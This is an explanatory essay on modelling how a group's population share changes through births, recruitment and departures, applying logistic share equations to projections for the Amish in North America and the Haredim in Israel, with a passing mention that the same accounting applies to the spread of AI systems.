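# Replacement by births and by recruitment: projecting how groups, beliefs and AI influence spread

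## How a group's share changes through births, recruits and departures

A group's share is the fraction of a population that belongs to the group or holds a particular trait. It seldom stays fixed, because one group may have more children than another or have them earlier, outsiders join, and members leave. Demographers study the births, sociologists of religion study the joining and leaving, and researchers in cultural evolution study how beliefs and habits pass from person to person. All of them are tracking shares. The same accounting applies to churches, customs, languages and AI systems. An AI system's influence can grow because somebody runs more copies of it or because more people start using it.

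Whether a small, growing group will replace the majority, and how soon, depends partly on whether it grows through births or recruitment. Growth through births depends on family size and on whether the children stay. Growth through recruitment depends on contact with outsiders and their willingness to join, so it can start or stop more abruptly. Two groups that grew at the same rate over the past fifty years may therefore have quite different prospects if one grew through births and the other through recruitment.

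### Births, upbringing and switching

The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* gives about 2.1 as the rate a group typically needs to hold its size. For 2010–15, it reports rates of 3.1 for Muslims, 2.7 for Christians and 1.7 for people with no religion.

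A projection needs a yearly growth rate, which can be roughly estimated from fertility as r = ln(F/2.1)/T, where F is the total fertility rate and T is the length of a generation in years. With three children per woman and a generation of 28 years, a group grows by about 1.3% a year and doubles in 54 years (0.693 divided by the growth rate). If women have their children three years earlier, growth rises to 1.4%, even if each woman still has three. The Amish have large families and take in few converts, so nearly all their growth comes from births.

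Children add to a group's future only if they stay. Retention is the fraction of children raised in a group who belong to it as adults. Switching means belonging to a different group as an adult than in childhood, and conversion is switching into a religion. Of every 100 people aged 18 to 54 who grew up Christian, Pew Research Center estimates that 17.1 have left, so retention is about 83%; only 5.5 people joined for every 100 raised in the faith. Those losses outweighed Christians' high fertility, and their share of the world's population fell. The Institute for Family Studies estimates that religious Americans would need about 2.4 children each to offset their losses. With a replacement level of 2.1, a group needs that many if it keeps seven of every eight children.

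How a person acquires a trait is separate from how many people are born. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973 (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). Their work introduced three directions of transmission that researchers still use. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, as when children grow up saying grace because their family does. Oblique transmission comes from other members of the parents' generation, such as a teacher or a preacher. Horizontal transmission runs between peers, as when a student takes up smoking because her friends smoke.

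How much people take from their parents and how much from their peers depends on the trait. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, compared Australian students with their parents and friends. Parents' scores for religiosity predicted the student's about twice as strongly as friends' scores did (standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.27). For screen use, friends' scores were the stronger predictor (0.22 against 0.15). But friends may resemble each other because they chose each other, and parents share genes with their children, so neither coefficient measures influence alone.

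### The share equation

Call the group A and everyone else B, and write p for A's share, which leaves 1 − p for B. Start with births alone. If A's numbers grow naturally at a rate r_A per year and B's at r_B, then A's share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

The factor p(1 − p) appears because one group's share can rise only if another group's share falls. A's share changes slowly when A is tiny, because there are few A parents to have the extra children, and when A is nearly everyone, because few others are left to displace. Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, use the name "demographic imperative" for the principle that, all else being equal, the group with the higher rate of natural increase gains share.

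To model recruitment by contact, suppose that people in B meet others at random, so that a fraction p of their meetings are with members of A. Let β be the yearly rate at which they would join A if everyone they met belonged to it. The flow into A is then βp(1 − p). B recruits from A in the same way at a rate γ, so A loses γp(1 − p). *Model 3*, part of Alex Mesoudi's online course in simulating cultural change, derives the one-way version in steps of a generation: p′ = p + p(1 − p)s, where p′ is the share in the next generation and s is the chance that someone who meets a carrier of the favoured trait adopts it. The trait spreads slowly at first because there are few carriers to copy, then quickly, then slowly again because few people are left to switch.

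Some people change without anyone's example. A member loses faith after a bereavement; a reader arrives at one through books. Let e be the yearly rate at which members leave A in this way and j the rate at which outsiders join. The flows are ep and j(1 − p), with no second factor, since nobody has to meet anybody. Joining without contact also produces a different curve. In *Model 2*, from the same course, the share climbs most steeply at the very start and then flattens. Putting all the terms together gives

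dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B + β − γ) − ep + j(1 − p).

The whole bracket is A's growth advantage, s. The leavers counted by e join B. People who leave the population altogether, such as emigrants, are subtracted from r_A inside the bracket, because their departure adds nobody to B.

When e and j are both zero, the equation has a simple solution. Take the odds, p/(1 − p), and their logarithm. Dividing the equation through by p(1 − p) turns the left side into the rate of change of the log odds and leaves s alone on the right, so that

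ln[p/(1 − p)] = starting value + st.

The log odds of a group's share rise in a straight line whose slope is the growth advantage, while the share itself follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Epidemiologists use this to track new strains of a virus. For example, Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022), in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*, estimate a coronavirus variant's advantage by fitting a line to the log odds of its frequency. With an advantage of 4% a year, a group that starts at 1% of the population takes 60 years to reach 10%, another 55 to reach half and another 55 to reach 90%.

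### One curve, several routes

Births and contact recruitment are added inside the bracket, and p(1 − p) multiplies both. An advantage of 2% a year could come from faster natural growth with no conversion, from equal birth rates and net recruitment of 2%, or from a 3% lead in births that steady losses to B's persuasion reduce by a third. All three produce the same curve, so a forecaster who has only the shares cannot tell which one occurred.

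Game theorists have reached the same equivalence. For two types, their replicator equation is the births-only equation above with payoffs in place of growth rates. Fontanari (2024) proves in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* that a large population of imitators also follows the replicator equation. Sandholm (2009) notes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that one can derive such dynamics from people's choices or from births and deaths.

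The formula for a trait's spread may not even show whether people learn it from parents or from acquaintances. In *Model 6*, another part of Mesoudi's course, a child with two A parents gets the trait, and a child with one gets it with probability 1/2 + s/2. Adding up the cases gives p² + p(1 − p)(1 + s), which simplifies to p + p(1 − p)s, the same formula as for copying a random acquaintance.

*A mathematical model of social group competition* (Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, 2010) treats the growth of religious non-affiliation as the result of switching alone, with no births or deaths. People move towards the group that has more members and a higher "perceived utility". In the version the paper settles on, the unaffiliated share x follows dx/dt = cx(1 − x)(2u − 1), where u is the perceived utility of being unaffiliated and c sets the pace. This is the share equation with β = cu, γ = c(1 − u)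 and every other term at zero. The model fits data from 85 regions and countries well, and it implies that religion eventually disappears wherever u exceeds one half.

A constant difference in birth rates would also have produced logistic curves. Abrams and colleagues chose u to fit each region's curve, so u reflects everything that shaped the curve, including any gap in fertility between believers and the unaffiliated. Their result is decent evidence that the unaffiliated share grows logistically, but it does little to show that switching alone drives the growth or that u measures how useful people find religion.

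Conservative Protestant churches in the United States had been gaining on the "mainline" ones (chiefly Methodist, Lutheran, Presbyterian and Episcopalian), and Hout and colleagues identified five possible sources of the shift. Mainline members might be defecting to conservative churches, which was the explanation most writers on the subject had focused on. Conservative women might also be having more children, fewer conservatives might be moving to mainline churches, more mainline members might be quitting Protestantism, or newcomers to Protestantism might be favouring conservative churches. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks people for both their present denomination and the one they grew up in, so the team could simulate each flow separately.

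In separate simulations, births alone reproduced 76% of the mainline decline across cohorts born between 1903 and 1973. Defection from mainline to conservative churches, the popular explanation, reproduced only 4%, because its rate had barely changed in seventy years. A fall in movement from conservative to mainline churches reproduced 36%. Because each percentage comes from its own simulation, they do not add up to 100.

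It is harder to work out how a group's share changed when nobody has asked people about their upbringing. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated populations in which they knew how traits passed between people, then checked whether group-level statistics would reveal it. A record of change over time revealed more than a snapshot did. Even so, they advise using such data to rule out unlikely processes rather than to identify the one responsible. Their simulated traits gave nobody an advantage, so the result applies only loosely to a group that is steadily gaining share.

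### The ceiling that departures set

If A has a constant positive advantage and nobody leaves, its share rises toward 100%. Leaving slows that growth and lowers the share at which it stops. When j is zero, the equation becomes dp/dt = p[s(1 − p) − e]. Growth stops when 1 − p = e/s, so the ceiling is 1 − e/s.

In an invented example, group A has a growth advantage s of 4% a year and a leaving rate e of 1% a year, so its share has a ceiling of 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At that level, the growth advantage adds 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.75 percentage points, a year, and departures remove the same amount (0.01 × 0.75). B survives because people who leave A join it. Departures also slow A's growth. Starting from 1%, A reaches half the population after about 167 years, compared with 115 without departures. A leaving rate of 1% a year removes about a quarter of the members over a 28-year generation. If e is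 equal to or larger than s, A's share dwindles to nothing, however high its birth rate.

Joining without contact keeps a group from vanishing. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) combines contagion, joining without contact, and leaving in one model, without births or deaths, and estimates their rates for obesity from a long-running study of Framingham, Massachusetts. People became obese at 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact, and stopped being obese at 4% a year. Those rates imply a long-run prevalence of about 42%. Without contagion, it would be one third. Models of product adoption in the tradition of the marketing scholar Frank Bass include both kinds of joining but no leaving, so everyone in them eventually adopts.

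Church rolls and censuses record growth after departures, but s is growth before them, so using recorded growth as s gives the wrong ceiling. While the invented group is small, its recorded numbers grow about 3% a year faster than B's, with the 1% who leave already subtracted. A forecaster who enters that 3% as s and subtracts e again gets early growth of 2% and a ceiling of 67%. Setting e to zero instead gives the right growth for the early decades but wrongly predicts total replacement. Converts can also be counted twice, if the recorded growth rate already includes them and the forecaster adds β.

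A long enough record gives some warning of departures, because they reduce the slope of the log odds as the group's share grows. The slope is s − e/(1 − p), so in the invented example it starts at 3% a year, falls to 2% when the group is half the population, and reaches zero at 75%. Falling fertility also reduces the slope, however, so a decline in the slope does not by itself prove that people are leaving.

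### The order of work

These points suggest projecting a group's share in four steps: measure births, correct for people leaving, add recruitment, and test the result against the past. Births come first because a difference in birth rates keeps changing groups' shares even if nobody changes their mind, though the difference may not stay constant. Hout and colleagues found that among American women born at the beginning of the twentieth century, conservative Protestants had about one child more than mainline Protestants, but among those born in 1951 the gap was 0.15 of a child. A projection that assumed the early gap would last would have badly overstated the conservative advantage.

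Correcting for people who leave a religion requires data on adults old enough to have settled on an affiliation. According to a Deseret News article on a Pew Research Center analysis, 82% of Protestant parents have a teenager who also identifies as Protestant, but those teenagers have years left in which to switch. Hout and colleagues dropped respondents under 25 because religious affiliation is in flux until the late twenties or later. Surveys of adults also miss some losses, because parents sometimes choose not to raise their children in the family religion, and Pew Research Center notes that such children do not count as switchers. The group loses them, but its retention rate stays the same.

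Recruitment is harder to estimate, partly because β depends on whom people prefer to copy, which models of biased learning study. *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth* (2018), in which "enthusiasts" convert the unbelievers they meet, deliberately omits births and deaths, so it covers only periods short enough for the omission to be acceptable. Migration should be counted separately because arrivals can raise a group's share even when the group has no growth advantage. The Muslim share of Lebanon's population rose by five percentage points between 2010 and 2020, and Pew Research Center attributes much of the change to refugees from Syria.

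Hout and colleagues ran their full model over the cohorts born from 1903 to 1973. It produced a 23-point fall in the mainline share, close to the actual fall of 22 points. Since the inputs came largely from the same survey, the match is better evidence that the model's accounting is sound than that it can forecast. The errors of the births-only version are more informative. It followed the cohorts born up to 1937 closely, but it predicted too much decline among those born from 1938 to 1951 and a levelling off among those born after 1960 that did not happen. This version left out a change in switching: conservative Protestants who had moved up in education became less likely to join mainline churches, with the proportion who switched falling from 27% in the 1925 cohort to 11% in the 1973 cohort.

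## Projecting a closed high-fertility group: the Amish

The Amish are a Christian group whose German-speaking ancestors began to settle in Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. They live in rural settlements, travel by horse and buggy, and mostly speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, at home. *Amish Population Profile 2026*, from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, puts their number in the United States and Canada at 421,200. Hardly anyone joins from outside. Cory Anderson, a demographer, told Penn State that he had found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years. A forecaster can therefore set recruitment to zero and project growth from family size, generation length and the fraction of children who stay Amish.

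### Counting the Amish

No central registry lists Amish people, so researchers estimate the total from several kinds of record. The basic unit is the church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Many settlements print directories that list each household's members, their dates of birth and marriage, and often whether the grown children are still Amish. Correspondents, or "scribes", send local news to Amish periodicals such as *The Diary*, and many report at the end of the year how many households their settlement has. The Young Center combines these sources with an almanac and local informants.

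Districts are easy to count, but their number is a poor proxy for population. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, points out that districts vary greatly in size and that splitting one raises the count without adding people. Each half may need years to grow back to the old size. These errors matter little in a settlement with hundreds of districts, but most settlements have only a few. Average district size varies even among the largest settlements. Figures in the Young Center's *Twelve Largest Amish Settlements, 2026* (2026) imply about 117 people per district around Holmes County, Ohio, 151 around Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and 240 around Heuvelton, New York.

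Donnermeyer counted households instead, using the scribes' reports for 2009 to 2014 and comparing only settlements that reported in two consecutive years. Growth ranged from 2.8% to 3.9% a year, and the average doubling time was 20.5 years. Settlements with fewer than 30 households doubled in about 10 years and those with more than 100 in about 27, partly because families move from old settlements to new ones. Scribes in shrinking settlements may be less likely to send in figures, which would make the true doubling time longer than 20.5 years. Smaller families today would also not slow the growth in households for about two decades, because the couples who set up house this year were born some twenty years ago.

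### Family size and retention

*Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimates Amish fertility in two ways. One uses women in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, who speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home. The other uses a compilation of 71 directories that cover about 90% of the Amish. Both methods gave a total fertility rate of just over six. The agreement is reassuring because the two sources have different weaknesses. The survey sample includes some people who are not Amish, while the directories leave out many of the strictest churches. Anderson's own figures are 6.1 children per woman, 7.2 per married woman, and retention of about 85%.

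The averages cover groups that differ widely. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* (Troyer, 2022) found that births per woman rose with strictness, from 5.76 in the progressive New Order churches to 10.42 among the ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish. Retention also seems to rise with strictness. Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* gives estimates of 60% for the New Order, 86% for the Old Order and 97% for the Andy Weaver churches, which restrict technology more than the Old Order does and strictly shun former members.

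Retention has also changed over time. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) traced the grown children of families in the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The youngest were 25 when the directory came out, so a few more may have left since, but most people who leave do so as young adults.

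### From generations to years

A closed group multiplies in each generation by

R = (children per couple ÷ 2) × retention.

We divide by two because each couple's children replace two parents. Some people never marry, so we use the average for all women, 6.1 children, rather than the 7.2 for married women. With 85% retention, R = (6.1 / 2) × 0.85 = 2.59, so each generation is about 2.6 times the size of the one before.

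The yearly growth rate r is again ln(R)/T, where T, the length of a generation, is the average age of mothers at all their births, not only the first. Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community* gives 23.5 as the average age at which Holmes County women first become mothers. Earlier research reviewed in *Reviving the Demographic Study of the Amish* (Colyer, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) puts the last birth at about 37. The midpoint is roughly 30, and the births by age in Stone and colleagues' samples give a similar average. So r = ln(2.59)/30, or 3.2% a year, with a doubling time of 22 years. Dividing by 2.1 instead of 2, to allow for early deaths and the slight surplus of boys, lowers the rate to 3.0%.

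The Young Center estimates that the Amish population grew 3.35% a year between 2000 and 2025. Retention could explain most of the difference, since the simple formula gives 3.4% at 90% retention, and Anderson thinks even fewer people have been leaving in recent years.

Applied to the three Holmes County groups with both figures, the formula gives very different rates:

| Group | Births per woman | Retention | Growth per generation (R) | Growth per year |
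|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | × 1.73 | 1.8% |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | × 2.62 | 3.2% |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | × 3.78 | 4.4% |

These rates are rough, since the fertility and retention figures come from different studies and the calculation uses the same generation length for all three groups. But the ranking fits the age structures in *Amish Population Pyramids* (Colyer, Stein and colleagues, 2022), which are based on the 2010 directory. Of the three groups, only the New Order lacked the broad base of children typical of a fast-growing population. If the gaps in growth last, the strict churches will make up a growing share of the Amish and raise the average growth rate.

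### How fast the Amish are doubling

The Young Center repeats each year the usual estimate that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. An earlier Young Center text, quoted by MercatorNet, gives an average doubling time of 19.63 years over the last century. Recent growth has been slower. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) reports that the population rose from 177,910 in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025, a doubling time of about 21 years. From 2017 to 2026 it rose from 318,390 to 421,200, a doubling time of about 22 years. In the latest year it grew by 10,245, or 2.5%, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years.

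The last figure deserves little weight. The estimates grew by about 3.5% a year between 2021 and 2024, then by 2.5% in each of the next two years. If growth had really slowed that much, the population would be adding about 4,000 fewer people every year, which seems unlikely because birth rates and retention normally change slowly.

The district figures suggest another explanation. The estimates for both 2024 and 2025 average 132 people per district. In 2026 the number of districts rose by 5.5%, from 3,114 to 3,285, while the average fell to 128. If the average had stayed at 132, the 2026 estimate would have been about 433,500 and the doubling time 13 years. The doubling time calculated from one year's growth can therefore range from 13 to 28 years, depending on how many people the compilers assume per district.

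Individual settlements show the same problem. According to Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), Lancaster gained 34 districts in the latest year but only 810 people, and Holmes gained ten districts while its estimated population fell by 265. The article gives migration or a change in counting as possible reasons, and notes that a few of the year's "new" settlements were older ones that the compilers had only just learned of. Two slow years in a row may be a sign that growth is weakening, but the nine- and 25-year averages are a much safer basis for a projection.

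### When would the Amish reach 10%, or half?

The United States and Canada have roughly 385 million people, so the Amish share is about 0.11%, which gives log odds of −6.82. The log odds have to rise by 4.62 to reach −2.20, a share of 10%, and by 6.82 to reach zero, a share of one half. Dividing each rise by the growth advantage, s, gives the number of years it takes. If the Amish grow at 3.35% a year and everyone else's numbers stay constant, the Amish will be a tenth of the population in 138 years and half in 203.

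| Amish growth per year | Everyone else's growth | 10% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35% (2000–2025 average) | 0 | about 2165 | about 2230 |
| 2.5% (latest year) | 0 | about 2210 | about 2300 |
| 3.35% | 0.5% | about 2190 | about 2265 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | about 2255 | about 2365 |

The first row agrees with Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018), which puts an Amish takeover more than 200 years away even if current trends continue. But a difference of 0.85 percentage points in Amish growth moves the halfway date by 70 years. If the rest of the population grows by 0.5% a year, roughly the recent American rate, that can add another 65 years. One child fewer per woman would lower the formula's growth rate from 3.2% to 2.6% and postpone the halfway date by about 50 years.

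Errors in the rate matter more when the advantage is smaller, because the wait is a fixed distance divided by s. Reducing an advantage of 3.35% by a tenth of a percentage point delays the halfway date by six years, while the same reduction to an advantage of 2% delays it by 18. The starting count matters far less. If the Young Center had missed one Amish person in ten, the dates in the first two rows would be only three or four years earlier.

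These dates ignore the limit that departures place on the Amish share of the population. If 15% of each generation left, the share would level off between 80% and 90%, but the halfway date in the first two rows would be only five to ten years later.

The uncertainty is modest over a few decades. The two growth rates give about 940,000 and 770,000 Amish by 2050. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, expect close to one million by then, barring large schisms. Donnermeyer's doubling time has also been accurate over a short period. Applied to a 2010 estimate of 250,771, it predicts about 431,000 people in 2026, 2% more than the Young Center's figure.

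### What has to stay the same

Extending these rates for two centuries assumes that the Amish will always find somewhere to live. Greksa and Korbin estimate that an Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage worker needs only two to four acres of grazing for horses. If the Amish were as numerous as the rest of the U.S. population is today, they would have about 73 million households. They would need 2.9 billion acres at 40 acres per household, which is more than all the land in the United States, or between 150 and 290 million acres at two to four acres per household.

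Most Amish families have already left farming. In the Holmes settlement, the proportion of men who farm fell from 71% in 1965 to 11.4% in 2025, though it is still 41% in Lancaster. Other families have moved to cheaper land, which can limit the Amish share of the population around an old settlement even while the total Amish population grows quickly. When there were about 251,000 Amish, Peaceful Societies reported that they made up 42% of Holmes County and that Donnermeyer thought they might be the majority within 15 years. The most recent figure for their share of the county is about 46%.

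Their neighbours would also have to keep tolerating them. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports the writer Aaron Renn's argument that privileges such as exemption from self-employment tax may not last once the Amish become numerous and prosperous. This is a conjecture, and it remains untested because the Amish are only a thousandth of the population.

Retention has little room to improve because it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 70% to 95%, roughly what happened in Geauga, adds as much to growth as a rise from six children per woman to eight. The Amish could also lose whole congregations at once, because the Young Center counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy. Several new factions have formed in Lancaster, and if one of them adopted cars, all its members would drop out of the count.

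In *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, Greksa (2021) found that the total fertility rate in the Geauga settlement fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014, yet the settlement grew by 3.0% a year from 1993 to 2014. A Marginal Revolution article found that fertility in Geauga had fallen about as much as American fertility in general. It attributes the Amish decline to the economy, since Amish businesses sell to outsiders and Amish use of contraception had hardly changed.

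Data from Lancaster show almost no decline in fertility. Donnermeyer, in *Lancaster County Amish*, reports an average of 7.4 births for women who married in the 1890s and 7.2 for those who married in the 1980s, even though many men had left farming in between. Those women have finished having children, so the figure is weak evidence about couples marrying now. In Holmes, the median number of children in the directories fell from six in 1996 to four in 2010, but Colyer and colleagues warn that the dataset has many scanning errors, including death dates earlier than birth dates. A bishop told them that families in his district were getting smaller because "we listen to our doctors".

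Stone and colleagues found that fertility had fallen among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers since the late 2000s but had risen among Germanic-language speakers without telephones, who probably belong to stricter churches. They describe any overall decline as very modest.

Fertility could fall much faster. Among the Hutterites, a related group who live communally, women who married in the 1950s averaged 10.4 births, while those who married between 1985 and 1995 averaged 4.8. A proportional fall would take the Amish from 6.1 children per woman to 2.8. With 85% retention, they would then grow by about 0.6% a year, barely faster than a population growing by 0.5%.

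## Allowing for falling fertility and people who leave: the Haredim in Israel

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, centre their lives on strict observance of Jewish law and, for men, years of full-time religious study. About 1.3 million of them live in Israel, roughly one Israeli in eight. The main streams are the Hasidim, who follow dynasties of rabbis; the "Lithuanians", whose communities centre on the yeshiva, or religious academy; and the Sephardim, whose families mostly came from the Middle East and North Africa. Like the Amish, the Haredim have large families and run their own schools. But their fertility has fallen noticeably in the past two decades, and many people join and leave, so projecting their future growth from past growth is riskier than it is for the Amish.

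Israel drafts most Jewish men and women at 18, but most young Haredi men do not serve, and Haredi parties tried to write their exemption into law during the war that began in October 2023. In *Haredim in Israel 2050*, a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, Malach, Yakir and Portal (2026) estimate that Haredim make up 23.5% of the 18-year-olds liable for service and will make up 40% by 2050. These shares are much higher than the Haredi share of all Israelis because Arab citizens are not liable. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, about 30 percentage points fewer than other Jewish men. The study estimates that GDP per head will be about 10% lower by mid-century than it would be if Haredim studied, worked and earned like other Jews. Calculations in the OECD's *Context, modelling approach and key results* also start from the official forecast.

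### The rival forecasts

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, the official forecaster, projects that Haredim will rise from 11% of all Israelis in 2015 to 20% in 2040, 24.4% in 2050 and 32% in 2065. The Jerusalem Post also reports the Haredi share with Arabs left out, which rises from 14% to 40% over the same period. That population consists of Jews and "others", who are mostly non-Arab Israelis not registered as Jews.

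The Bureau previously expected slower growth. According to Jewish News' *Charedim and Arabs set to dominate Israel population*, the Bureau's 2012 forecast was 4.5 million Haredim in 2059. Its next forecast was almost 5.3 million for the same year, or 29% of a projected 18 million Israelis.

Two research institutes project a smaller Haredi share. Malach and colleagues project that Haredim will make up 18% of all Israelis in 2040 and 22% in 2050. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs projected in its 2023 report that they would make up a quarter of Israelis by 2065, according to Haredim 10's *Significant decline in the growth rate of the Haredi population*. A year later it lowered this to between 20% and 22%, according to Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*.

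Both institutes therefore arrive at 22%, but fifteen years apart. The log odds make the forecasts easier to compare, because their yearly rise gives the growth advantage that each one implies:

| Forecast | Starting share of all Israelis | Projected share | Implied growth advantage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bureau of Statistics | 12.6% (2020) | 24.4% (2050) | 2.7% |
| Central Bureau of Statistics | 11% (2015) | 32% (2065) | 2.7% |
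| Israel Democracy Institute | 11.5% (2020) | 22% (2050) | 2.6% |
| Haredi Institute | 12.5% (2024) | 20–22% (2065) | 1.4–1.7% |

The Bureau and the Israel Democracy Institute expect the Haredim to gain on other Israelis at nearly the same pace. At the Bureau's pace, the Democracy Institute's 11.5% in 2020 would grow to 22.5% in 2050, so about four-fifths of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different figures for 2020. Extended to 2065 at the same pace, the Democracy Institute's forecast would reach 29%. The Haredi Institute expects the Haredim to gain only about half as fast, which would put them at 17% or 18% in 2050.

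### Who counts as Haredi

Israel keeps no register of Haredim, so each forecaster needs a rule for identifying them. The Bureau's forecast relies on how people describe themselves in its Social Survey. Malach and colleagues use school records and count a person as Haredi if more than half of the family attended a high school under Haredi supervision. The two estimates of the Haredi share of the population in 2020 differ by 1.1 percentage points, or about 100,000 people.

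The Bureau may also have caused some of that gap by expecting too much growth in the first few years. Its 12.6% was a projection from 2015, and its later estimate for 2019, reported by Israel National News, was 1,094,828 people, or 12% of Israelis.

An error of this kind in the starting count matters more for the Haredim than for the Amish, whose projected dates hardly depend on that count. The Haredim are already an eighth of Israelis and the forecasts run for only 25 to 50 years, so starting with a tenth more or fewer Haredim changes their projected share of the population in 2050 by about two percentage points.

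### Following children through school

The Bureau projects the Haredi population by aging each age group forward and applying births and deaths (a cohort-component projection). It assumes that nobody becomes Haredi or stops being Haredi. Weinreb and Blass (2018) set out to measure movement into and out of the group in *Trends in Religiosity Among the Jewish Population in Israel*, a paper for the Taub Center, a social policy research institute.

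Other researchers had used the Israel Social Survey, which asked people how religious they were and how religious their home had been when they were 15. Weinreb and Blass distrusted the answers for several reasons. People may exaggerate how much their religiosity has changed. Haredim made up about half of those who did not give an interview in 2006 but less than 6% of those who did, and recent converts are probably more willing to be interviewed than people born into the community. The survey also undersampled small localities, where former Haredim are more likely to live. These two gaps in the sample would make joining look more common, and leaving rarer, than they are.

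Weinreb and Blass also objected to the small sample. In 2012 the survey reached only 178 people in their twenties who had grown up Haredi, and 91% of them were still Haredi. Weinreb and Blass give a 95% confidence interval of 82.6% to 99.4%, but they mistakenly doubled the margin of error, and their own formula gives about 87% to 95%. Pooling six years of the survey narrows the interval to between 89.5% and 93% but does not remove the biases, so sample size is the weakest of their objections.

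Weinreb and Blass used Ministry of Education records, which cover every pupil in the country. Israeli Jewish schools fall into three sectors (secular, state-religious and Haredi), and they first tested whether each had as many first-graders as past births implied. They converted fertility rates by level of religiosity into yearly growth rates, assuming a generation of 27.5 years, and applied these to the number of first-graders in 2001. Births in 1996 determined the expected growth for 2002, and so on up to 2015. They left out children born abroad and corrected for pupils who repeat a year, which is more common in Haredi schools.

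Haredi first-grade enrolment rose from 16,659 to 27,668, an increase of 3.6% a year. It kept up with the projection until 2012, then fell 3.7% to 7.1% short in each of the next three years. Births implied almost no growth in secular schools, but their first-grade enrolment rose by about 1,230 a year. Weinreb and Blass attribute most of the excess to immigrants from the former Soviet Union and to Arab pupils in Jewish schools, and the remaining 200 to 250 children a year to families becoming less religious. That last estimate is shaky because they subtract the average number of Arab pupils, which hardly changed, from a yearly increase.

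The second test followed individual children born between 1992 and 2003 from first to eighth grade. Of those who began in Haredi schools, 89.8% of girls and 87.3% of boys were still in one in eighth grade. Only 0.4% of pupils who began in secular schools had moved to Haredi ones. Haredi schools had a net loss of 20,271 pupils, or 7.7% of the total. Adding a small loss before first grade, Weinreb and Blass conclude that about 8% of children born Haredi have left for a less religious sector by age 14.

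Some of these children probably were never Haredi. Parents from other backgrounds sometimes choose Haredi schools for young children because the day is longer and the school provides meals, then move them elsewhere later. Weinreb and Blass reply that such pupils should raise first-grade enrolment above the number expected from births, and that no surplus appeared. But their projection starts from actual enrolment in 2001, which already included such pupils. If these pupils made up the same share of first-graders in later years, they would not produce a surplus over the projection.

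Regev and Gordon make a similar objection in *Trends in Joining and Leaving the Ultra-Orthodox Sector* (2021), another study for the Israel Democracy Institute. They add that some schools under Haredi supervision actually serve other religious families. They also cite unpublished work by Noam Gruber and colleagues at Israel's National Economic Council, who found that nearly all the children who moved out of Haredi schools had fathers who never studied in a yeshiva. The 8% figure therefore probably overstates the share of children from established Haredi families who leave by age 14, and it excludes everyone who leaves later.

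Election results also suggest that some people leave. United Torah Judaism, a Haredi party that does not seek votes from outsiders, won 125,000 votes in 1999 and 210,000 in 2015. Weinreb and Blass calculate that, given Haredi birth rates, it should have won 247,000 in 2015. Some of the missing voters may have stayed Haredi and chosen another party.

### A ratio mistaken for a share

Weinreb and Blass assumed that the Haredim lose a net 15% of each generation, since people go on leaving after eighth grade. To apply this loss to the Bureau's official 2012 forecast, they cut Haredi fertility by 15%, counted those children as non-Haredi Jews, and repeated the step every five years until 2059. Across the Bureau's low, medium and high versions, this lowered the projected number of Haredim for every 100 non-Haredi Jews from 46–59 to 30–39.

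In the medium version, the number of Haredim for every 100 other Jews falls from about 50 to about 35. That is a fall from 33% of all Jews to 26%, but readers have often taken the ratios themselves for percentages. The Taub Center's press release first gives 50% and 35% as shares of the Jewish population, although it explains the ratio correctly further down. JNS's *The future of Israel’s ‘haredi’ population* repeats the 50%. If Arabs are a fifth of the population, as in the Bureau's later forecast, the revised projection puts Haredim at about 21% of all Israelis in 2059.

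That result depends on an assumed loss of 15%, nearly twice the loss that the school records show, though Weinreb and Blass consider it on the low side. It also depends on the forecast they corrected, which the Bureau has since raised by almost a fifth.

### Departures and arrivals among adults

Regev and Gordon measured switching among adults by linking school and population records to the Bureau's labour force surveys. Their main difficulty was establishing who had grown up Haredi. They began with high schools that were certainly Haredi, such as those under Haredi supervision that entered no pupils for the state matriculation exams. They then classed a doubtful school as Haredi if more than three-quarters of its pupils' siblings attended schools already on the list, and repeated this until they had classified every school. About 5% of the schools under Haredi supervision turned out to serve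 other religious Jews.

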